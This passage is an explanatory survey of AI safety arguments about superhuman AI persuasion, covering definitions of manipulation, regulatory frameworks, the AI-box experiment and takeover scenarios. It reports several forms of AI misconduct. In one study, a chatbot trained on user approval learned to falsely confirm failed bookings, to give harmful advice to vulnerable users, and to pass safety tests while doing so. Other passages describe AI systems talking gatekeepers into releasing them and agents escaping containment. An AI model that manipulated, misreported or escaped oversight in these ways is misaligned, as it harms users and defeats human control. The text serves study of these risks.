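# Superhuman Persuasion and Manipulation by AI: What the AI Safety Community Argues

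## What counts as persuasion, manipulation and superhuman persuasion

Superhuman persuasion is the hypothetical ability of AI systems to change people's beliefs or actions more effectively than the best human persuaders. Much of the argument about it comes from the AI safety community, a loose network of academics, laboratory staff, independent researchers and bloggers who study how advanced AI could do severe harm and how to prevent it. Many of them use the online forum LessWrong, where the usual word for this ability is "superpersuasion".

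The AI safety community cares about AI's influence over people partly because a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not want it to have) could do a lot in the physical world, even without a body, by getting people to act for it. Developers also rely on people to notice when something is wrong and switch the system off, and those people would base their decisions partly on what the system told them. Another worry is that propagandists or swindlers could pay to use a persuasive AI.

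Whether AI could realistically achieve superhuman persuasion depends a good deal on what the term means, and people who disagree about it often define it differently.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

The broadest term is "AI persuasion", which the researchers Burtell and Woodside define roughly as any process by which an AI system changes its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended the change. It covers both an explanation of long division and a romance scam. Narrower terms classify influence by its effect on the person being influenced.

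*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) classifies influence by whether the target knows about it and assents to it. Influence is persuasion if she knows about it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if she knows but does not assent. If she does not know about it, she can neither consent nor resist, and manipulation falls into this category.

Coercion leaves someone with only one acceptable option. A mugging victim, for example, reasons soundly in handing over the wallet. Manipulation interferes with the reasoning itself. Deception means intending to give someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues count it as a special case of manipulation, because a person can manipulate someone without planting a false belief.

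Some kinds of influence are hard to classify. A graphic picture of a diseased lung gives a smoker no new information, so it is hardly rational argument, but it does not seem clearly manipulative either. Philosophers still dispute the exact definition of manipulation, but a workable one is influence that the target is not properly aware of and has not agreed to.

### Four axes of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and their co-authors Henry Ashton and David Krueger focused on manipulation that no designer intended. If a company tells its chatbot to cheat pensioners, the source of the manipulation is clear. It is harder to classify the behavior of a video site's software that was built only to increase watch time and has learned to exploit people's reluctance to abandon a long series halfway through. The team reviewed earlier definitions and found four recurring ingredients, which they call axes: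 incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive towards some behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward, the score that training pushes it to increase. Carroll and colleagues test for incentives using a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. Its nodes represent the system's decisions, its reward, and things in the world, including a person's beliefs, moods and preferences. The system has an incentive to influence the person if a path of arrows runs from its decisions, through the person's beliefs, moods or preferences, to its reward.

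Take a recommender system, the software that picks which posts a user sees. At time t it shows posts a(t) to a user in state s(t) and collects a reward r(t), perhaps a click. The posts also change the user a little, so that next time she arrives in state s(t+1), and the next reward depends on that state:

a(t) → s(t+1) → r(t+1)

If the developers train the system on the sum of all its rewards, this path ends in something the training optimises, so the system has an incentive to turn the user into someone who clicks more. Training it on r(t) alone removes this incentive because the path no longer reaches anything the training optimises. The system can still manipulate the user's mood to earn a click within a single step, for example with an enraging headline.

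Carroll and colleagues add that becoming more persuasive can give an AI system an incentive to change people, even if its objective stays the same. A system whose outputs barely affect people has little incentive to change them, because doing so is impossible or not worth the effort. Once influencing people is easy, the incentive will often exist.

The test is hard to turn into a definition because someone has to choose the nodes, and it is unclear where a person's beliefs stop and her preferences begin. As of 2023, nobody had applied the method to language models. An incentive to manipulate also doesn't determine whether a system will do so. A system with the incentive may never learn how to manipulate, and an untrained system could manipulate to any degree by chance.

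The intent requirement is meant to distinguish accidental influence from systematic influence. Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves some objective. They stress that this definition makes no claim about machine minds and doesn't excuse designers. Ashton's test, which borrows from criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Another approach is to change how the system's actions affect the world and watch whether it adapts. If it keeps finding new ways to exert the same influence over a person, planning is a reasonable explanation.

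Tests like Ashton's require knowing the system's goals and its model of the world, which nobody can read directly from a language model. But if the definition leaves out intent, a system that happens to commit one manipulative act while exploring at random would count as a manipulator. Financial regulators also differ on whether intent is necessary, since American law requires it for market manipulation and British law does not.

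Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Asking her is an unreliable way to measure it, because people misjudge what software is doing and tend to say yes to leading questions, and even the engineers do not fully understand their models. Researchers can instead measure how well people understand the system, for instance by testing whether they can predict its outputs, on the theory that understanding leaves less room for hidden influence. It is also unclear what exactly the person has to be unaware of. Most users know that a recommender exists, but very few know how it ranks posts, and if ignorance of the ranking is enough, nearly everything online counts as covert.

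Carroll and colleagues nonetheless think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. This is plausible because it is the only one of the four factors that separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A persuader and a mugger can both have incentives and intentions, and a mugger also does harm, but their targets know what is happening.

They report a counterfactual definition of harm, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Measuring harm this way requires knowing how she would have turned out otherwise. Significant change alone can't count as harm, because people change anyway and often for the better, as when a news feed keeps them informed. Some researchers instead try to estimate how a user's preferences would have drifted with no recommender. But "no recommender" could mean random posts, newest posts first, a competitor's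 site or no site, and each gives a different answer. Choosing a baseline also involves a political judgment, such as whether a system harms a user by keeping her in the centre when she would have drifted to the right on her own.

### Three cases

The definitions are easier to judge against examples, and the 2023 paper supplies three good ones.

Someone who does not want a friend to board a plane tells him about several real, recent crashes. The speaker clearly has a motive and has planned what to say, but the friend doesn't realize that the speaker is trying to influence him. This is manipulation, even though every statement is true. It is also deception if the speaker believes the flight is safe but wants the friend to think it is dangerous. The harm depends on how much the trip mattered to the friend. Checking an AI's statements for accuracy would not catch this kind of manipulation.

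Organ donation is a less clear case. Registrations are far higher where the form makes everyone a donor unless they opt out, because people tend to leave a default alone. (Carroll and colleagues swap "opt-in" and "opt-out", but their explanation, inertia, only fits the opt-out version.) The officials who choose the default intend this effect. The rule is public, but most people don't notice its influence on them, so it is covert in only one sense. The outcome is arguably good, but one can still object that the form bypassed people's deliberation to get it. The default isn't manipulation under a definition that requires bad outcomes, but it may be under one based on bypassed reasoning.

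A mathematics tutor is the clearest counterexample to the view that incentive and intent are enough to make a system manipulative. The tutoring system chooses the order of exercises, and its reward rises as the student learns. It is designed to earn that reward by changing the student's beliefs, and it would be useless if it didn't. On this view, the tutor is manipulating the student. The sensible answer is that it isn't, because a student can consent to having her beliefs about algebra changed.

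So the incentive test is a poor definition of manipulation. It is still a useful warning sign, because Carroll and colleagues expected incentives to cause a significant portion of learned manipulation, and developers can change incentives. They concluded that, without an agreed definition or reliable measurements, nobody could rule out that AI systems were learning to manipulate people unintentionally. They thought this was reason enough to take precautions, such as making auditing easier.

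### What happens when models train on approval

A year later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, created the situation that the incentive test is meant to flag. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which responded with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the replies the simulated users liked, and repeated the process.

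In one set of conversations, users asked for help with a temptation such as drug use, and some gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged it. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, which the user could not see. In others, users sought advice on a risky first step or asked about politics. The chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the downsides of risky choices, and agreed with political views however extreme.

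The most important result is that the model learned to single out the users who rewarded bad advice. The team reran the therapy-style conversations with only 2% of users rewarding such advice, and gave those users background traits suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model gave them bad advice while giving everyone else sound advice. Its average behaviour looked fine, and standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model.

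Attempts to fix the problem did not go well. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, barely changed the behaviour but improved scores on the safety tests, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. Having a second model veto harmful conversations before training worked better in some cases. In the booking scenario it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This closely resembles the plane-crash case, and it arose because the filter had stopped training from rewarding outright lies.

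The experiment provides only suggestive evidence about intent. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies by citing the user's welfare, and it quite often showed a willingness to manipulate users for their own good. But the researchers acknowledged that such written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's output.

The larger weakness is that the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues called one of their scenarios unrealistic. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues replied that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to reward bad behaviour, which seems plausible. They also cited a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

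More recent work has moved to human participants. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) published a study that measures how well a model's manipulation works ("efficacy") separately from how readily the model attempts it ("propensity"). The researchers recorded people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to a non-AI baseline or to a model under explicit or non-explicit steering, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. The non-AI group is a practical answer to the baseline problem because it shows how much people change without the model, but it cannot show whether the extra change was bad for them.

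### Superhuman compared with whom, and at what?

Whether an AI's persuasion counts as superhuman depends on which humans it is compared with and on what task. On some comparisons, AI is already superhuman. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were reliably better than expert humans at changing people's views on policy and the amounts they might give to charity. Many LessWrong writers use "superpersuasion" to mean something different, closer to persuading a guard to open a locked door.

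They also disagree about which methods count. Some include only talk, while others include blackmail, bribery and lies, which makes superhuman persuasion far easier to believe in. Under Carroll and colleagues' definitions, however, blackmail is coercion, and being very good at it would not in itself make an AI better at changing people's minds.

One scale proposed on LessWrong has five levels, with the fourth split in two. It corresponds loosely to the four tiers in *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in which OpenAI graded the dangers of its own models.

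| LessWrong level | What the AI could do | Nearest OpenAI tier, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade on some subjects, but less well than a friend or a competent salesman | Low: as persuasive as a low-quality article |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match an acquaintance who badly wants something | Medium: a typical opinion piece, or a conversation with a typical person |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Give someone a new cause to live for, as history's most persuasive people did | High: a "country-wide change agent" |
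| 4a. Mass charisma | Do the same to many people at once, with a pitch for each | No separate tier |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Get people to do some things wholly out of character, by means nobody understands | Critical: almost anyone acts against their natural interest |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Produce any action the body can perform | None |

People disagree about which of these levels an AI system could reach. The 2026 experiments do not clearly establish AI's current level, because the levels differ in what the persuader can get people to do as well as in how often it succeeds. For example, an AI could be better than every professional canvasser at shifting opinions on tax and still be unable to recruit a disciple.

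OpenAI called its top tier a "superhuman persuasive threat". Under its rules, the company could not release a model that still scored High after safeguards, or further develop one that still scored Critical. OpenAI also noted that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce it at almost no cost. Quantity therefore mattered at every tier, which may be why the scheme had no equivalent of level 4a.

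Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the category. It kept only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, with "severe" meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria. It would handle persuasion through usage rules, including a ban on political campaigning with its tools, and by investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory matter. Critics on LessWrong thought the company was judging the risk by its present, reversible form. They have a point, because in 2023 OpenAI had described Critical persuasion as a "powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and it is hard to see how that is not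 severe. Perhaps the company no longer expected models to reach that level, but it did not say so.

Legal requirements have since brought the subject back. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new document lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and manipulation is the only one without graded tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

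Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The threshold remains in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, and is still labelled "exploratory". A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably result in severe additional harm. For such models, Google recommends moderately strong protection against theft. It argues against stronger protection because such harm would unfold slowly and society could defend itself. The April version also introduced lower, early-warning thresholds for some dangers, but not for manipulation. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, described the same arrangement in September 2026.

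Under Google's threshold, "additional" harm means harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI, so the comparison is between two states of society rather than between a model and a human persuader. A model at level 2 could reach the threshold if enough people talked to it about the right topics, while a model with extreme influence over a single user might never come close.

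## Yudkowsky's AI-box argument

An obvious precaution with a powerful AI that might be dangerous is to run it on a computer whose only link to the outside world is a text channel to one person, and to keep it there until its developers are convinced that releasing it is safe. AI safety writers call this arrangement an AI box and call the person who decides about release the gatekeeper.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the proposal on a web page in 2002. However good the hardware is, he argued, the gatekeeper is still a human being, and an AI that thinks faster and better than people would talk her into opening the box. His case rests on three premises:

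1. Humans are not secure systems. The right words could get someone to do a thing she had firmly resolved not to do.
2. If a gatekeeper cannot imagine an argument that would move her, it does not follow that no such argument exists.
3. If a human playing the AI can talk a resolved gatekeeper round, a far more capable mind could do so too.

If all three hold, a box that depends on someone's refusal stops working once the AI inside is capable enough.

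### Are humans secure?

Yudkowsky defended the first premise at more length twenty years later, in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that someone from the thirteenth century who was shown the design of an air conditioner still wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws she has never heard of. He thinks people understand their own brains about as badly, and he points to strange things brains do, such as seeing optical illusions, going into manias and falling under hypnosis. A superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at tic-tac-toe, which is simple enough for anyone to play perfectly, but Yudkowsky expects people to lose in a domain as complicated as the human mind, and not to understand why even if they saw the winning move.

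This makes it plausible that minds have weaknesses nobody has found yet. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could reach them by typing, or use them to produce one particular decision. An optical illusion, for example, is not known to have made anyone unlock a door. A sceptic on LessWrong argues the other way by comparison with chess, where a mediocre player will beat a superhuman program that is missing enough pieces. Being limited to text might handicap an AI in a similar way.

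The second premise is hard to deny. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky says that someone who can't think of a convincing argument has only run a mental search that "hasn't yet turned up a path". But a failed search doesn't show that a path exists, either. He needed an actual case of someone who was sure she would refuse to release the AI and then released it, so he offered to play the AI himself.

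### The experiment

Two people, one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper, exchange text in private for at least two hours. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the person playing it pays the gatekeeper a sum they agreed on beforehand.

The AI player may lie and argue in any way, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. To win, the player must get the gatekeeper to let the AI out knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking her into typing the words of release doesn't count, and neither does getting her to accept a gift that a real AI could use to escape, such as the blueprint for a tiny factory.

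The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up, and she can't consult friends or insist on a committee. In the game, she alone has the right to decide. The AI player controls the results of any test she runs. If she demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one, and both players then treat the cure as real. Under Yudkowsky's rules, she never has to give in and can resist by "logic, illogic, simple refusal to be convinced", or by dropping out of character. She also has the final say in any dispute about the rules.

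After the game, neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree to. Yudkowsky said this secrecy spares both players embarrassment and stops onlookers from reading the winning argument and deciding that it would never have worked on them.

Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after his second game. For the first two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though he says he followed the later rules for the AI player anyway.

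### Three wins in five games

In March 2002 Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell, with $10 at stake, and Russell let him out. In July David McFadzean also let him out, with $20 at stake. Both men had said beforehand that they couldn't be persuaded. At the time Yudkowsky would play only people who wanted to contain superhuman AI in a box and couldn't imagine how even such an AI could change their minds.

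*Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games with higher stakes. People had begun offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could get out, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. These opponents seemed to him more curious than convinced. He won the first game, lost the next two, and then stopped because he didn't like "the person I turned into" when he began to lose.

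Accounts of Yudkowsky's record sometimes overstate it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that his simulated superintelligence "often won" and suggests that this may have helped persuade the early AI safety community to give up on containment.

Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are too few to give a useful estimate of the success rate. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the result would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't, and the first two differed from the last three in their convictions and their stakes. Yudkowsky also played the AI every time and chose when to stop, and he would have had three wins in three games if he had stopped two games earlier.

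Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but his argument doesn't depend on how often the gatekeepers lost. They claimed that nothing anyone could type would persuade them, and a single genuine win disproves that claim for the gatekeeper who made it. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the wins were genuine and whether anything about them would apply to a real AI.

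### Later games

Other people have played since, with mixed results. The LessWrong user Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI in January 2013, then reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013). Another post in late September 2013 reported two more losses. Tuxedage thought that gatekeepers should win by default and that AI victories were the exception.

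The gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage said that, on reflection, he no longer stood by his decision, and that he had gone through a phase of wanting to let the AI out. Such a phase would be enough for a real AI to get out, because the gatekeeper only has to agree once, even if they later regret it.

More than a decade later another LessWrong user, datawitch, wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024). Datawitch had been certain of winning against a housemate, Ra, but gave in after about four hours, with no money at stake. In the comments, other players said that they had won as gatekeepers, one of them "with ease". Another suspected that the published games over-represent wins for the AI, which seems very likely, since there is little to write about when a gatekeeper just says no for two hours.

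### Objections to the games

The secrecy rule is the games' biggest weakness as evidence. A reader of datawitch's post pointed out that a gatekeeper could have taken a bribe to report a loss, or conceded to make people take AI risk seriously. Yudkowsky says that he bribed no one, had no clever trick, and "just did it the hard way", but outsiders can't rule out either possibility because they have only his word and his opponents' to go on.

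There are good reasons for secrecy. Datawitch said things in the game that were too personal to publish, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. The same reader proposed a sensible compromise, in which a trusted third party reads the log and reports only whether anything improper happened. Something close to this has happened once, when a commenter on Tuxedage's post who had read the log of the winning game confirmed that it followed the rules. Nobody has reported doing the same for Yudkowsky's games.

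The players were also self-selected. Russell and McFadzean doubted the danger, which makes their losses more impressive, but they belonged to a small circle of people who already took superintelligence seriously and enjoyed arguing about it. One of Tuxedage's readers wondered whether such people lose because they are too willing to follow an argument wherever it goes. If so, someone less interested in argument might make a better gatekeeper. Another reader compared the gatekeeper's job to that of a two-year-old who won't eat his vegetables and can hold out against a much cleverer adult through stubbornness.

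The game also has lower stakes than the real situation, which makes it easier to let the AI out. Russell gave up $10, whereas a real gatekeeper might be risking everyone's life. Players know that no AI is present, as the LessWrong writer who proposed the five-level scale of persuasion points out about Yudkowsky's opponents.

But that knowledge also makes the AI player's job harder. A real AI might have a cure for cancer to offer, while Yudkowsky could only say that he had one, and he couldn't carry out his threats. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, so the games can't show how a gatekeeper would behave with a real AI.

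In practice, the gatekeeper's duty to keep talking is less of an unfair advantage for the AI than it seems, even though a real operator could walk away. Tuxedage complained that under Yudkowsky's rules a gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without reading it, and banned this in a revised version of the game. Developers also have little reason to build an AI they never talk to.

A gatekeeper who has sworn never to release the AI has an easy job, but the original proposal was to keep the AI boxed only until its developers were convinced it was safe. Any box used this way needs someone who is open to being convinced, and the AI can direct its arguments at that person.

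### Prisoners and superintelligences

Real prisons provide a much larger set of cases. Inmates have years to talk to their guards and strong reasons to want to leave. A user called Arenamontanus passed on this counterexample in *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a role-playing game's forum. A reader of datawitch's post made the same comparison, noting that the prisoners almost always lose. Another reader replied with examples of escaped prisoners, but the ones described had slipped away from an escort or broken out, which has little to do with persuasion.

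The prison comparison is good evidence that people can contain other people. Prisons succeed partly because, unlike in the game, a guard who is won over normally has no authority to release anyone, and colleagues would notice. Yudkowsky listed versions of the game in which the AI has to win over a committee, or someone who has the key but not the right to use it, but said he had no time to try them. His results therefore apply only to a box with one gatekeeper, which is a poor design.

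The usual reply to these objections is that a human player is a weak stand-in for a superintelligence. Datawitch concedes that the game's stakes are low but lists the ways it favours the gatekeeper. As gatekeeper, she has to hold out for only two hours, while a real gatekeeper would do it as a full-time job. The AI player can escape only if she agrees, while a real AI could also look for a flaw in the software. The AI player is also no cleverer than she is. Datawitch thinks that AI players winning at all under these conditions is at least weak evidence that a superintelligence would win.

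"Weak evidence" seems right. The reply works well against someone who says that no words could move her, and it also answers the comparison with prisoners, who are only human. It works less well against someone who accepts that she could lose a game for $10 but thinks she would behave differently with lives at stake. Answering her requires assuming that persuasive skill keeps growing with intelligence until it could move her even then. Current systems don't settle the matter, since Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that they probably don't yet out-persuade professionals in the world at large. Datawitch was already sure before the game that a superintelligence could get out, and says that this belief never rested on experiments.

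### What Yudkowsky argues now

Yudkowsky still makes the argument, but the gatekeeper has become less important to it. *AGI Ruin* repeats that boxing can work only on "relatively weak AGIs" (artificial general intelligences), and adds that an AI much smarter than people could probably get out if they even look at its output. In the catastrophe it describes, however, the AI has internet access. It orders custom-made proteins from a company, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix them. An ordinary swindler could probably manage this, and it takes far less persuasive skill than winning the box game because the target hasn't resolved to refuse anything.

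Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), still gives manipulation a role. In The Spectator's summary, a new superintelligence would probably need people's cooperation at first and might have to manipulate them to get it. But in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky describes the box argument as "how we used to answer", back when people could still claim that nobody would be foolish enough to connect such an AI to the internet. He also retells one of his games, saying that the gatekeeper staked $20 against nothing, whereas in the 2002 account Yudkowsky would have paid if the gatekeeper had refused. In both accounts, opening the box left the gatekeeper $20 worse off than refusing.

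Another supplement, *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), collects press reports of chatbots drawing people into delusions, including some people with no history of mental illness. It treats these reports as only "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AI could manipulate healthy people. That caution is sensible, because the supplement also says the chatbots didn't seem to be pursuing any strategy, and feeding someone's delusion is very different from getting her to take a specific action against her will.

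By 2026, real AI systems had escaped without persuading a gatekeeper to let them out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and quickly reached the internet. In July, agents hacked other companies. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the agents used social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access.

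However, people still decide whether to release a new model to the public. One reader of datawitch's post argues that the box argument now applies to this decision, since staff at AI companies read a model's output, decide whether the model is safe to release, and probably think of themselves as hard to fool. But unlike Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, these staff can ask their colleagues and run tests whose results the AI doesn't dictate.

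## Whether persuasion will come before general superintelligence

Yudkowsky's gatekeeper faces an AI that is already much cleverer than she is. But Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a post of 25 October 2023 that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and said this could lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

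Altman's post contains two independent claims, one about whether superhuman persuasion will come before general superintelligence and one about its consequences. Persuasion might come first and change very little, or it might arrive at the same time as general superintelligence and still do great harm. Fox News noted at the time that Altman didn't explain what the strange outcomes he mentioned would be.

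Altman came closer to describing one in October 2025, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Altman said most people who think about AI safety worry either that bad people will use AI or that a misaligned AI will take over on purpose. He found the possibility of AI models taking over by accident "much scarier and more interesting". If the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, he said, it might subtly convince everyone of something without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

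The accidental version could happen without superhuman persuasion if a model nudged a great many users the same way. Altman's 2025 worry could therefore be justified even if his 2023 forecast is wrong.

### Why an AI might persuade better than people

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) had already suggested how AI could become so persuasive. An AI can write many candidate replies and send only the most promising one, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. It doesn't get tired or leave when someone is hard to talk to. It is also cheap. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see them again for months, whereas an AI can check in as often as works best and adjust its advice using what worked for its other patients.

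The value of writing many drafts depends on how well the AI can tell which one is best. Suppose the drafts' effects on a listener follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the AI writes n drafts and sends the one it predicts will work best. On average, that draft beats a typical one by

gain = r × c(n) × σ

where r is the correlation between the predicted and true effects, and c(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 drafts, c(n) is about 1.77. An AI that ranks them perfectly gains 1.77 standard deviations, one whose predictions correlate with the truth at 0.3 gains about 0.53, and one that ranks them blindly gains nothing. Writing more drafts is a poor substitute for judging them well. Even with 1,000 drafts, an AI with a correlation of 0.3 gains only about 0.97 standard deviations, much less than a perfect judge gets from 16.

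Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this on real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. Chatbots then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made freely downloadable models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, but leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average. The researchers suspect that the commercial models' replies were too similar for choosing among them to help much, which corresponds to a small σ in the formula. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain.

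Burtell and Woodside also saw reasons why AI might be worse than people at persuasion. It has no body, so it can't use body language to win trust, and it can't recommend a restaurant from experience. People often distrust new technology, especially when they distrust the company or government behind it, though some may trust a machine more than a person. People also tend to conform to those around them, and it was unclear in 2023 whether a private chat with an AI would create the same pressure.

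### From persuasion to loss of control

Burtell and Woodside describe how persuasion could cause people to lose control of their future, starting with AI that is more persuasive than 99% of humans and spreads without regulation. This AI isn't superhuman, since the remaining 1% is about 80 million people, but those people can't talk to everyone at once.

Machines would then hold most of society's persuasive power, and people would come to believe what the machines told them. Those beliefs might depend on the few people who run the systems, or on the systems' incentives. For example, people might come to hold beliefs that make them more predictable or more profitable as customers. False ideas could spread more easily, because an AI could quickly invent a story to explain away any inconsistency someone noticed. Companies have a commercial reason to stop their products from stating obvious falsehoods,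 but much less reason to stop plausible ones that users won't catch.

The weakest step in the argument is from persuasive AI to AI that dominates what people believe. For that to happen, people must get much of their information and advice from AI, and the AIs must argue for similar conclusions. If rival systems argue for opposite conclusions, being highly persuasive doesn't give any one of them control over what people believe.

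Burtell and Woodside consider four remedies and think none would work completely. A ban would have to be very broad, because almost anything can persuade, even the restaurants abroad that the Thai government supports to improve the country's image. A national ban also wouldn't stop foreign systems, and governments are unlikely to trust one another with an exemption. Requiring AI to identify itself would help somewhat, but people can be persuaded by something they know is a machine.

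Making AI truthful looks more promising to them, but a system can mislead people with true statements, like the man in the plane-crash case, and more capable systems' claims will be harder to check. Training for honesty might even reward a model for deceiving itself. Legal remedies have gaps too. American regulators ignore advertisers' boasts, such as "this is the best product ever", because customers discount them, but customers might believe the same boast from an assistant they trust. All four remedies are also harder to enforce once people can download a model or steal a copy.

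A 2020 LessWrong essay argued that political and religious movements would use persuasion tools to keep their members as well as to recruit new ones, which would probably lead to fewer and stronger ideologies. The essay predicted that the tools would improve gradually, and it did not predict that AI would drive the world insane. But it argued that even a modest decline in public reasoning would make it harder for society to notice and solve AI safety problems, and so bring forward the point at which it is too late to act.

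In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) was more concerned that ideologies could become permanent. At present, ideologies lose followers when children drift away from their parents' religion or converts lose interest. Highly persuasive AI could prevent much of this loss, which would favour the ideologies whose followers spread them most aggressively. People would also have a reason to shut out other views, for fear that someone else's AI would manipulate them or their children. At the extreme, Barnes thought, this could lead to stable authoritarianism or to isolated groups that can no longer cooperate. Barnes nonetheless judged the threat perhaps a tenth as large as that from misaligned AI in general.

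### Does persuasion depend on general ability?

Barnes also gave the best argument for Altman's view that persuasion will come first. She argued that an AI can learn persuasion from conversations that last minutes or hours, while running a company or planning a takeover requires acting sensibly over months. Feedback on persuasion is also cheap. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats, after which they could report what they now believed.

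Even so, Barnes gave only a 15% chance that "highly competent" persuasion would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. To count, an AI would have to get about half of people to trust it above their other sources for at least a few days, even after a warning that it might lie. Barnes, who called all these numbers "very made-up", gave 30% each to two easier cases: a companion with as much influence as an opinionated partner, and an assistant that people rely on to filter their news.

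In 2025 experiments published in Science, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a language model's persuasiveness depends on its general ability. They had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, and rate their agreement with a political statement before and after. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive: using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after the main training run. A small model that anyone can download was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o once the researchers added their method for picking its best reply. Telling models to argue with facts and evidence raised their effect from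 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving them personal information about the user added less than half a point. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

These results support Altman in one respect, because they show that a model can be persuasive without being brilliant at everything. But they also suggest that general progress won't automatically produce extraordinarily persuasive models. The team estimates that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about 3.2 points.

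Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, link persuasion more closely to general capability. They note that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025, and conclude that such general gains are making models much more persuasive. In two experiments with 19,145 people, seven recent models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for cheaper in-state college tuition, AI conversations raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for a short video by a human advocate. The same group had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion with an older model.

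However, Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall, even though its reported score on a broad exam of expert knowledge was about double that of a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier. Comparing AI conversations with videos of 30 to 60 seconds also favours AI, because only a conversation can answer a person's objections.

### AI against human persuaders

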